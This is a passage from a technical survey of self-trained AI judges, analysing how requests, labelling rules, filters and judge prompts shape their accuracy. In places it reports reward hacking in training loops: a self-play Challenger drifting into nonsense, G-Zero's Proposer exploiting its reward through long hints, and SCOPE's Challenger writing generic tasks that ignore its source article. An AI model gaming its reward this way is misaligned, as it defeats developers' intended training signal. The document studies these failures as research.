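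The safety and mathematics rows also differ from the other two in how the answers were labelled. For safety, the researchers took prompts and answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences, and used those preferences to decide which judgements to keep. For mathematics, a model wrote several solutions to each problem in GSM8K, and the researchers counted a solution as better if its final answer matched the reference answer. Because training these two judges relied on human preferences or an answer key, their results can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

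Coding and reasoning make a fairer comparison because both sets of requests came from WildChat and the researchers built the answer pairs in the same way, without human labels. On difficult chat, the judge trained on reasoning requests scored 70.6% and the one trained on coding requests scored 55.9%, below the model's 58.9% before any training. There is only one trained judge per source, and the two sets may have differed in size, but a gap of 14.7 points is hard to attribute to chance. The choice of requests can apparently determine whether self-training helps or hurts on a given kind of question.

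### Machine-written requests that start from human ones

In Self-Rewarding Language Models, Yuan and colleagues had a model write new instructions for each round. For each new instruction, they gave Llama 2-Chat 70B eight examples, and it wrote another of the same kind. Six of the examples came from the human-written Open Assistant instructions used in the first stage of training, and two were instructions the model had already generated. The researchers then used filters from an earlier method, Self-Instruct, to remove instructions that shared too much wording with others, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length.

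Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the new requests, belongs to a family of models trained on more than a million human annotations, which Yuan and colleagues contrast with their own small seed set. They used it to save time, and checked by hand whether their self-trained models could have written the requests instead. Given 30 sets of examples, every version of those models wrote new requests each time, though the later versions tended to also answer them. In a deployed system, Yuan and colleagues would prefer requests from real users, so that training matches what users want.

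The generated requests closely resembled the human ones. When both sets were plotted on a map that places similar texts near each other, they overlapped well, as the researchers had hoped. But a generator that imitates its examples can also reproduce their gaps. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to MT-Bench questions out of 10, and over two rounds of self-training the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17. The average for the remaining categories, such as writing and the humanities, rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues think the difference probably arose because the Open Assistant requests underemphasise reasoning.

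The size of the difference depends on the measure. Mathematics and reasoning gained slightly more as a proportion of the starting score, at 9% compared with 6%. They gained much less as a proportion of the points still available, at about 6% compared with 38%, which fits the authors' reading better. But the cause may be something other than the seed set. Mathematics did not improve on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that self-training mainly helps a model use what it already knows, so a model weak at mathematics would have little to draw on. Repeating the training with a seed set rich in mathematics would separate the two explanations. The scores are also only indirect evidence about judging, because they measure the model's answers and not its verdicts.

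### Requests written from a prompt alone

Language Self-Play, G-Zero and SCOPE try to do without human requests altogether. Their results show what people still have to supply when a model writes the tasks, and a self-trained judge can practise on such tasks too, as J-Zero's does. But all three train a model to answer requests, with a fixed judge or none, so they can't show how a judge's accuracy would change.

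In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in two roles. As the Challenger it writes a request, and as the Solver it answers that request several times. The Challenger's prompt has a slot for the type of task and another for a template to fill in, and if both are empty the model uses its own judgement. The Challenger is told to write requests that stress-test the Solver. These can be easy, hard or "simply noisy", but a language model must be able to carry them out.

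The Challenger's reward is $-V(q)$, where $V(q)$ is the average reward that the Solver's answers to request $q$ receive. The Challenger therefore gains by finding requests that the Solver answers badly. These can include nonsense, so a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The game still broke down in some runs, and with one reward model the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful.

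Kuba and colleagues responded by writing a definition of quality. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, two of which concern the request: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the instruction is "clear, specific, and well-structured". With $V_Q(q)$ as the average of these scores, the Challenger's reward became

$$-V(q) + V_Q(q)$$

and training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

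The added criteria keep requests intelligible, but the reward doesn't penalise requests for resembling earlier ones. When the researchers applied self-play to a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, its win rate against the original model rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational requests. Its performance fell on Koala, which contains the sort of requests people type into chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because their method favours structured, orderly requests, and they name more diverse requests as a goal for future work.

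Their main comparison is also limited as evidence about human requests, because it compares two sets of machine-written ones. Starting from the original model, self-play reached an overall win rate of 40.6%, and reinforcement learning on the Alpaca dataset reached 40.9%. Yuan and colleagues note that an OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca instructions in the style of Self-Instruct. The experiment leaves open how either set would compare with requests from users.

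### Setting the mix of tasks in words

The prompt in *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies what to ask in much more detail. One model, the Proposer, writes a request and a short hint on how to answer it well, and a second model, the Generator, learns from the difference the hint makes. The Proposer's prompt calls for a request "that a real user might ask" and lists eight kinds of task, including writing, advice and role-play. It limits reasoning and mathematics to roughly one request in six and puts heavy weight on the other kinds. It also includes two complete examples, one of them a request for a resignation email.

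In the terms of the loss above, the researchers wrote some of the shares $w_c$ into the prompt. The reward then determines which requests of each kind the Proposer learns to write. If $a$ is the Generator's answer to request $q$ without the hint $h$, and $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that answer, the main part of the reward is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

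where $\pi$ is the probability that the Generator gives to each token after the ones before it. The value is high when the hint makes the model's own first answer look much less likely. An easy request scores low because the hint adds little, and so does a hard request with an uninformative hint.

Huang and colleagues added penalties because a Proposer trained on $\delta$ alone could exploit it. One penalty applies to hints longer than about 200 characters, since a long hint can shift the Generator's probabilities through length alone. Another applies to repetition. A program groups requests in the same batch that share much of their wording, and each request loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. A request in a group that fills a quarter of the batch loses 0.25, a large penalty given that the average $\delta$ in the final training data was between 0.04 and 0.06 for every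 category. That data excludes the higher-scoring half of the pairs, so typical values during the Proposer's training may have been larger. The program compares only wording, so two requests for the same career advice in different words could both escape the penalty.

After the first round, the training data for one of the two models tested consisted of 30.2% advice, 17.4% writing, 9.6% explanation, 9.6% mathematics, 9.0% code and 24.1% other tasks. Mathematics stayed well under the limit of one in six, and the data emphasised other kinds of task, as the prompt asked. The filters also affected these figures, so measuring how much the prompt's wording contributed would require a second run with a different prompt. The figures cover only one round, so they don't show whether variety shrinks as training goes on.

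Qwen3-8B-Base improved at mathematics even though under a tenth of the data was devoted to it. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 7.19% to 12.40% over two rounds. Huang and colleagues argue that the habit of breaking a problem into steps transferred from open-ended tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved much less, from 0.42% to 0.63%.

They also compared G-Zero with R-Zero, an earlier self-play system limited to questions with checkable answers. R-Zero raised the Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 10.42% to 14.92%, but its score on the strictest test of following instructions fell from 43.07% to 37.56%. G-Zero reached 11.15% and 43.81% on the same tests. One would expect this pattern if a model improves mostly at the tasks it practises, although the two systems also calculate their rewards differently.

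### Documents in place of requests

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives its task writer, the Challenger, an English Wikipedia article and one of four task types that the researchers chose: long-form question answering, summarisation, planning or writing. The Challenger can search for related documents before it writes a task. The Solver must then answer by searching, without seeing the original article.

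A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge, and it also writes the criteria for grading each answer. Before that, it applies two checks to the task: whether the people, places and things mentioned are clear enough for the Solver to look up, and whether the task concerns the source article. A task that passes earns a reward for being neither too easy nor too hard. If $\bar g$ is the Solver's average score, from 0 to 1, this reward is

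$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\bar g - 0.5|}{0.5}\right)$$

A task earns the full reward of 1 if the Solver averages 0.5 on it, half if the Solver averages 0.75, and nothing if the Solver always fails or always completes it. When the researchers assemble the Solver's training data, they also discard tasks with an average below 0.2 or above 0.8.

People wrote none of this system's requests, but the tasks get much of their variety from the range of subjects in human-written Wikipedia articles. This variety depends on keeping the tasks tied to the articles. When Kwan and colleagues removed the two checks, the Challenger learned to produce generic tasks that disregarded its article and on which the Solver still scored moderately, and the tasks converged on a narrow range. Without the checks, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.4 across eight benchmarks after three iterations, compared with 43.1 with them and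 37.7 before training. The two versions scored similarly through the second iteration, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failure.

The Challenger also had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it after the first iteration, its tasks became too easy for the Solver, whose average score rose to 0.71. The benchmark average reached only 40.5.

For comparison, SCOPE also trained the same three starting models with the same judge on about 9,000 prompts that people had selected.

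| Starting model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

The machine-written tasks did about as well overall as the curated prompts. The curated prompts came with grading criteria from more powerful models, while SCOPE's judge wrote its own criteria, so the two columns differ in more than who wrote the requests.

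The contrast was largest in creative writing, where training on curated prompts lowered the scores of two of the three models and SCOPE raised all three. Kwan and colleagues take this as a sign that skills from document-based tasks carry over to other kinds of work. A simpler explanation may be that "writing" was one of the four task types the researchers told the Challenger to produce.

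## The rule that decides which answer is better

Self-training without human verdicts still requires a source of correct verdicts, and the labelling rule is that source. Each rule rests on an assumption about what makes one answer worse than another. The labels are only as accurate as that assumption, and they directly train the judge to spot only the faults that the rule produces.

### Answers to a slightly different question

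In Self-Taught Evaluators, the losing answer is a good answer to an altered instruction. The prompt asks that it not suit the original instruction, but it should otherwise be as fluent and well organised as the winner. A judge therefore can't pick the winner by its polish and has to compare each answer with the original instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler rule of asking the model directly for a bad answer. A judge trained this way on the same requests scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for one trained on altered instructions. The starting model had scored 75.4, so the simpler rule still produced 5.3 of the 8.4 points gained with altered instructions. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because a model asked for a bad answer writes an obviously bad one, which gives the judge little practice at close comparisons.

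The altered-instruction rule fails when the alteration doesn't change what a good answer would contain. This seems to have happened in the published example about 16,200 and 12,000. The losing answer gives the "percentage increase from 12000 to 16200", while the winning answer gives the "percentage difference". Both are correct, and "increase" is arguably the more exact word. The rule still marks the first answer as worse, and the judge learns to justify that choice. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

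The rule also produces losing answers that usually address the wrong question, whereas many bad answers address the right question but make a mistake partway through. This may be one reason the judge improved so little on reasoning. Pairs built from right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems raised reasoning accuracy slightly more, though the requests also differed.

### Inserted errors and majority votes

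Lin and colleagues needed errors that a judge could detect only by looking at the image. For captions and other long answers, their model wrote two descriptions of the same image. They kept one as the better answer and had the model insert errors into the other, changing details such as numbers or the attributes of objects while keeping the style and length. In their example, the better answer describes a busy downtown with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys, while the altered one describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys.

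The rule assumes that the altered description is the less accurate of the two. *BabelJudge* (2026), which uses a similar rule to test judges in several languages, states that the labels are valid provided that the change strictly lowers quality. That benchmark starts from high-quality reference answers. Lin and colleagues start from descriptions by an 11-billion-parameter model, and these descriptions may already contain mistakes. If a description calls a red bus blue, changing the colour could correct it. And because the two answers began as separate descriptions, the altered one could still be more accurate after the model added an error.

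Inserting errors works poorly for questions with short answers. Changing "A" to "D" can make a pair too easy, and it doesn't imitate a mistake in reasoning. For these questions the model answers 16 times, and the rule treats its most common answer as better than a different answer drawn at random from the rest. The researchers use a question only if at least five answers are identical, so the "majority" answer may make up as little as 31% of the total. The rule relies on correct answers matching and mistakes varying, so it fails when the model misreads an image the same way each time.

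Lin and colleagues compared majority voting with the correct answers supplied by the datasets. Majority voting produced better judges, by an average of 8.6% on reasoning questions and 9.5% on questions about images, partly because more of its pairs survived the later filtering, which left more data. When the researchers cut the majority-vote data to the same size, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, so correct labels don't guarantee sound judgements to learn from.

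After four rounds, the gains varied widely by category.

| Benchmark and category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 | +0.210 |
| VL-RewardBench: general | 0.297 | 0.503 | +0.206 |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 | +0.047 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: questions about images | 0.565 | 0.689 | +0.124 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge | 0.506 | 0.556 | +0.050 |
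| Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning | 0.517 | 0.531 | +0.014 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 0.317 | 0.329 | +0.012 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general | 0.590 | 0.591 | +0.001 |

Hallucination questions test whether a judge notices details that aren't in the image, which is close to what the inserted errors teach. Neither rule produces pairs that teach what the safety questions test, because Lin and colleagues chose not to have the model write toxic or biased answers. They give this as the likely reason for the weak safety result. Safety accuracy fell to 0.289 after the first round.

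That explanation can't be complete, because the text judge in Self-Taught Evaluators improved by more than 22 points on safety without any pairs built for safety. It started from a much larger model, which may already have encoded the relevant preferences and needed only training in applying them. When a rule never produces a certain kind of fault, the omission seems to matter most if the starting model can't already recognise that fault.

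The judge's result in the general category of Multimodal RewardBench was flat overall, but its accuracy at identifying the more correct answer rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one of the category's two sources and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on the other, a captioning dataset. Lin and colleagues suspect that the captioning dataset's images were more varied than those used in training.

### J-Zero's training loop and its two rules

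J-Zero's Judge scores the Solver's answers during training, so mistakes in its labels can affect the other models as well. Each iteration has three stages. The Challenger first trains for 5 steps to write tasks that the Solver handles badly. The Solver answers each task several times, and the Judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. If the average score is $\bar r$, the Challenger's reward for a properly formatted task is

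$$\max(0,\; 1 - \bar r - r_{\text{rep}})$$

where $r_{\text{rep}}$ is a penalty for wording that resembles other tasks in the batch. A badly formatted task earns −1, less the same penalty.

The Challenger, now frozen, then writes a larger pool of tasks. A program selects the tasks where the Solver's scores vary most, because the Solver learns nothing from a task if all its answers score the same. The Solver trains on the selected tasks for 15 steps, which makes answers that score above their task's average more likely. Finally, the Judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to held-out tasks.

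Chu and colleagues wanted labels for these pairs that came from inside the loop but did not depend on the Judge's scores, so they wrote two rules to supply them. They rejected having the Judge label the pairs itself, as the model in Self-Rewarding Language Models did, because that could reinforce the Judge's existing biases.

One rule ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's answer to the same task. Both models begin as copies of one base model, but only the Solver is trained to answer. For the other rule, the Challenger splits a task into three to five simpler parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The rule ranks this combined answer above one that the Solver writes in a single attempt, on the assumption that a model is more reliable on the parts than on the whole.

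To check the labels, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, in both orders, and left out ties. Its choices matched the Solver rule's in 87.9% of cases at the first iteration and in about 66% later. They attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which neither model answers well and the gap between them narrows.

Agreement with the decomposition rule moved the other way. It was only 21.1% at the first iteration, stayed below half for the first three, and later reached roughly 70 to 80%. By this measure, nearly four in five of the first decomposition labels were backwards. The researchers trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so if ties were about equally common in both, the share of correct labels at the first iteration was

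$$\frac{87.9\% + 21.1\%}{2} = 54.5\%$$

which is little better than tossing a coin. Later it was around 70%.

Chu and colleagues argue that the Judge always has a usable signal because one rule is reliable early and the other late. But in the first iterations the Judge also trained on an equal number of decomposition pairs, most of them labeled wrongly. The wrong labels seem to have done little harm, since the Judge's average on the RM-Bench benchmark rose at every iteration. They might have done more if the Judge had not started as a finished reward model. The researchers could have held back the decomposition pairs until they became reliable, but nothing in the loop shows when that happens, and they learned it from a model outside the loop.

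Decomposition suits some tasks better than others. One published example asks for an elegant character sketch of a British aristocrat, and the Challenger splits it into physical appearance, age and social status, personality, backstory, and tone. The Solver can't set a sketch's tone separately from writing its sentences, so an answer combined from these parts may read worse than one written in a single attempt.

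Despite its poor start, the decomposition rule contributed more to the final result. The full system averaged 37.59 across its benchmarks, compared with 35.95 without decomposition pairs, 36.62 without Solver–Challenger pairs and 34.54 with a frozen Judge. However, the 0.67-point gap between the versions without each type of pair is too small to settle which rule matters more. Chu and colleagues think that decomposed answers helped because they show the Judge better work than the Solver can yet produce in one attempt.

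The agreement rates also depend on the checker, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers told it what to value for each type of task, such as a correct final answer in mathematics and compliance with every stated constraint in writing. They also told it to heavily penalise leftover text such as "Subtask 1:". A weak model combining partial answers might easily leave such text behind, which could account for some of the 21.1%. The checker, like other commercial models, also relies on human annotation. The percentages therefore measure how often a rule matches a judge that people helped to train. This is a sensible test for predicting human preferences, but it isn't independent of people.

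### How much a filter can correct

J-Zero trains on every pair that its rules label, whereas Self-Taught Evaluators and the vision-language judge filter out judgements that contradict the label. This filter can catch the rule's mistakes, since a good judge would disagree with a wrong label, but whether it does depends on how many attempts the judge gets.

Suppose that the rule labels a pair correctly with probability $q$, and that a single judgement is correct with probability $p$, independently of the rule. With two possible verdicts, the judgement matches the label if both are right, which has probability $pq$, or if both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The share of kept labels that are right is therefore

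$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

If $p = 0.75$, roughly the accuracy of the starting model in Self-Taught Evaluators on RewardBench, and $q = 0.9$, the rule labels 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly. The judge's verdict matches 675 of those correct labels and 25 of the 100 wrong ones. The filter keeps these 700 pairs, 96.4% of which are labeled correctly. It removes three quarters of the wrong labels, but also a quarter of the correct ones.

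Wang and colleagues sample 15 judgements per pair and keep the pair if any one of them matches. If the judgements are independent, the filter discards a wrongly labelled pair only when all 15 are correct, which has probability $0.75^{15}$, or about 0.013. The share of right labels becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,(1 - 0.25^{15})}{0.9\,(1 - 0.25^{15}) + 0.1\,(1 - 0.75^{15})} \approx 0.901$$

and the filter keeps almost everything, about 999 pairs in 1,000. On these assumptions, the filter hardly tests the labels, and the rule supplies nearly all of the supervision.

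The same 15 judgements would be much more informative under a stricter standard. If at least eight had to match the label, the share of right labels would be about 0.998. Lin and colleagues use another kind of stricter filter, which requires the right verdict with the answers in both orders. With one independent judgement in each order, the share would be 0.988, and the filter would keep about half the pairs. In practice it kept 19% in the first round and 43% by the fourth. The first figure may be low because the judge often chose whichever answer came first and so failed this test.

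Repeated judgements from one model aren't really independent. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats a judge's vote as a mixture of the judge's bias and random noise. When the judge is sampled 15 times, the noise varies but the bias stays the same. In the extreme case, all 15 verdicts on a pair are identical, and the filter works exactly as it would with one judgement. It keeps 70% of the pairs, and 96.4% of the kept labels are right.

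In a more realistic, intermediate case, the judge is always right on half of the pairs and guesses on the other half, so its average accuracy is still 0.75. The filter then catches the rule's mistakes on the first half and lets through nearly all of them on the second. The share of right labels is about 0.947. Correlation therefore makes the any-of-15 filter more selective than it would be if the verdicts were independent. It makes the stricter standard of eight matches less selective, because 15 correlated verdicts contain less information than 15 independent ones.

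A more serious problem arises if the judge tends to be wrong about the same pairs as the rule. Suppose that its accuracy is 0.75 when the rule is right but only 0.25 when the rule is wrong. With one judgement per pair, the share of right labels is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.9$$

so the filter removes a quarter of the data without making the labels any more accurate. If the judge made every mistake that the rule made, the share would fall to 0.871, and filtering would make the labels worse.

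Majority voting makes this kind of overlap more likely, because the same model produces the common answer and then judges it. A model that repeatedly misreads an image may also prefer the answer based on the misreading. This would help explain why more pairs passed the filter under majority voting than under correct answers. Yet the judges trained on those pairs did better on the benchmarks, so any extra errors did not outweigh the benefits. Lin and colleagues also compared early and late judgements on 20 examples without knowing which were which. They found the later reasoning better in 11 cases (55%) and the earlier reasoning better in 2 (10%). This suggests that the reasoning improved, although the sample is small.

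### Labels that predict one another

Agreement among a model's own verdicts is a weak check on someone else's labels, but it can also produce labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. ICM has no rule about how a good or bad answer came to be written.

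Let $x_i$ be a claim, $y_i$ its label and $D$ the whole labelled set. The method looks for labels that give a high value of

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to a label given all the other labelled claims, so the sum is large when the labels predict one another. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers specify what counts as a contradiction, which for comparisons means labelling A better than B and also B better than A.

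Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with random labels for about eight claims and then labels one claim at a time, choosing the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels. It repairs any contradiction and keeps the change if $U$ rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, more often early in the search.

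Wen and colleagues illustrate the objective with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The constraint allows only one claim in each opposing pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. In one of these sets, lying and cheating are both labeled the more harmless choice. This set is logically consistent, so the model's existing understanding of "harmless" must rule it out by making the sensible labels predict one another better.

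The experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no instruction tuning or preference training, so ICM avoids a large human input that most other self-trained judges start with. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own labels and compared it with versions trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
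| Spotting false claims (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Comparing answers (Alpaca) | 65.5% (crowdsourced) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Predicting a blog author's gender | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of the reference labels on three tasks and beat crowdsourced labels by 2.5 points on the fourth, Alpaca. People largely can't do the gender task, on which five recruited annotators scored only 60%. On Alpaca, each crowdsourced training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. The model trained on its own labels therefore predicted a group's verdict better than one trained on individuals' verdicts, but human votes still determined which answers counted as correct.

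The stated constraint is a single line of human-written logic. It did little on TruthfulQA but was essential on Alpaca, the task closest to an ordinary judge's. Without it, the search almost always gave every pair the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

The kind of error mattered as well as the number. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models learned less from them than from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes may form a pattern that a model learns easily, which helps when the pattern is close to what the developer wants and does harm when it isn't.

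### A test with Claude 4 Sonnet

Wen and colleagues also applied the method to a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They collected 5,000 pairs of outputs and used ICM to label which output in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The examples were too long to fit into one prompt, so they used a variant that divides the data into parts, trains on all but one part and relabels the part left out. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant over 250,000 attempts at tasks.

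The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison depends on a model that was probably trained partly on human labels.

When the researchers tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, the Claude 4 Sonnet judge trained on ICM labels averaged 0.79, below the judge trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was clearest on two difficult test sets, where most of the judges were close to chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. But with only 512 human labels, the human-supervised judge fell 6% behind the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels. For a strong model, ICM seems to be a good substitute when human labels are scarce, but worse than human labels when a developer can get thousands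 of good ones.

### Which concept the labels settle on

ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because this arbitrary preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. A few human labels could have revealed the preference.

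Moral judgement is a more practical test, since a developer can't be sure in advance that a pretrained model has a usable concept of it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four open-weight models. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements from the Norm Bank collection, ICM labels were at least 81% accurate for every model and more accurate than labels from the chat versions of the same models.

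Results were less even on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. The smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two outcomes. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The utilitarian questions also require fine distinctions, such as whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was better because a younger brother giggled or because he took a nap afterwards.

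The researchers also tested whether the models would affirm basic rights for 213 social groups. Pretrained models failed on 11.97% of statements and chat models on 9.85%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. In another experiment, they trained a reward model on 4,000 ICM labels, used it to label the rest of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model's accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a version trained on human labels.

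"Accurate" here means in agreement with crowdsourced opinion. Norm Bank records its contributors' opinions, and the annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The experiments show that pretrained models have learned much of this group's moral outlook from text, but not that the labels would suit people with a different outlook. A search for the most coherent set of labels also has no obvious way to represent disagreement.

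A model may also have the right concept and still settle on another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which truth competes with a more noticeable feature. They tested a method that uses less compute than ICM, which they did not test, and repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found the two methods similarly accurate. They also tested several methods that read a model's internal activity.

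In one experiment, researchers took a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem and altered one at random by adding punctuation, changing the tense or saying that a character agreed with the solution. Performance fell most when the alterations were most noticeable. In another experiment, they used political statements that a model could sort by either factual accuracy or political leaning. Most methods sorted by leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy, so they did well on leaning and badly on accuracy.

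The methods also struggled when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, and when some questions had no definite answer. Methods trained on labelled examples of an easier task had similar trouble, so the weakness also affects some training with labels. But a developer with no labels can't easily detect it, because labels that follow political leaning can predict one another just as well as labels that follow the truth. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles a model applies and check that it interprets them as intended.

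## The judge's prompt, criteria and verdict format

Once a labelling rule has settled which of two answers should win, the developer still has to write a judge prompt that tells the judge how to compare them. The developer chooses the qualities that make an answer good, the wording that explains the task and the form of the verdict. The same prompt usually governs every judgement in every round, so adding data doesn't reduce the effect of a mistake in it. These choices can still look minor, because they fill a page of text instead of a dataset and developers often copy them from earlier work.

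### Two prompts for the same judge

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a prompt can affect a judge's agreement with people. They had a Llama 2 70B model, trained on 3,200 instruction examples but no example judgements, score answers out of five under two different prompts. Its scores put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people had with one prompt, and 26.6% with the other.

The more successful prompt is additive. The judge gives one point if the answer is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and a third if it deals with the basics in a useful way. A fourth point requires a well-organised answer written clearly from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth requires expert knowledge and nothing superfluous. The judge then justifies the total in up to 100 words and writes the score. (The prompt also tells the judge to use knowledge from web searches,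 which this model could not carry out.)

The other prompt, which the researchers took from an earlier paper, describes five grades of answer, and the judge picks the one that fits best. Grade 1 is for vague, incomplete or off-topic answers, grade 3 for helpful answers that don't sound like an AI assistant, and grade 5 for perfect ones. This prompt also calls for brief reasoning followed by a score.

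| Agreement with human rankings | Multiple-choice prompt | Additive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Whole ranking identical | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked top | 23.5% | 39.6% |
| Spearman correlation | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kendall correlation | −0.16 | 0.23 |

A judge that tossed a coin would put about half the pairs in the right order, so 26.6% needs explaining. The negative correlations mean that the judge leaned towards the reverse of the human order, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. When a ranking has no ties, Kendall's correlation $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the share in the same order is

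$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

This gives 61.5% for the additive prompt, fairly close to the reported 65.1%, and 42% for the multiple-choice prompt, about 15 points more than the reported figure. Ties and unreadable scores would explain the 15-point difference if the researchers counted them as failures. Yuan and colleagues don't specify how they counted either, but the same model produced both when it scored answers for self-training. The reported gap of 38.5 points between the two prompts therefore probably reflects both worse judgement and a failure to produce usable scores.

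Yuan and colleagues think the model struggled to break the multiple-choice question into smaller ones about different aspects of the answer, whereas the additive prompt does this for it. That is plausible, but the two prompts also define a good answer differently. In the multiple-choice version, an answer that draws on personal experience and reads like a blog post fits the descriptions of both grade 1 and grade 3. Under the additive prompt, such an answer can earn its third point regardless of its voice. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant answers used in this test, so many of the answers may have read like personal accounts. Separating the two explanations would require comparing an additive and a multiple-choice prompt with identical criteria.

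The size of the effect may also be specific to this model, which was not trained as a judge. A model trained to judge with one prompt, or on many kinds of grading task, should depend less on exact wording.

### The values in a standard prompt

For Self-Taught Evaluators, Wang and colleagues reused the standard judge prompt from the MT-Bench and RewardBench benchmarks. The prompt instructs the judge to act impartially and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It should explain its choice briefly before giving a verdict in a fixed format.

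This list is a loose set of values. It doesn't weight the criteria, so the judge must decide whether a creative answer with a small error beats a dull, accurate one. It also favours depth and detail, which usually make an answer longer, but length itself is not supposed to matter.

The prompt's list of criteria doesn't include safety, but self-training greatly improved the judge's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs, so the judge must have applied a standard that the prompt didn't state. That standard most likely came from the earlier training of Llama 3 and Mixtral, which fills in much of what a short prompt leaves out.

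The human-labelled judge in the same study learned from a more explicit definition of quality. Wang and colleagues combined HelpSteer2's ratings for helpfulness ($h$), correctness ($c$), coherence ($k$), complexity ($m$) and verbosity ($v$) using the weights recommended for the dataset:

$$0.65h + 0.8c + 0.45k + 0.55m - 0.4v$$

Verbosity lowers an answer's total score here. An answer that scores one point higher than another on helpfulness but two points higher on verbosity, with all other scores equal, has a total 0.15 lower. Comparing constructed pairs with human labels therefore also meant comparing two ideas of what makes an answer better.

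Because the judge was trained with the benchmark's own prompt, some of its improvement may come from familiarity with that wording. Testing the trained judge with an unfamiliar prompt would show how much.

### Scores, forced choices and ties

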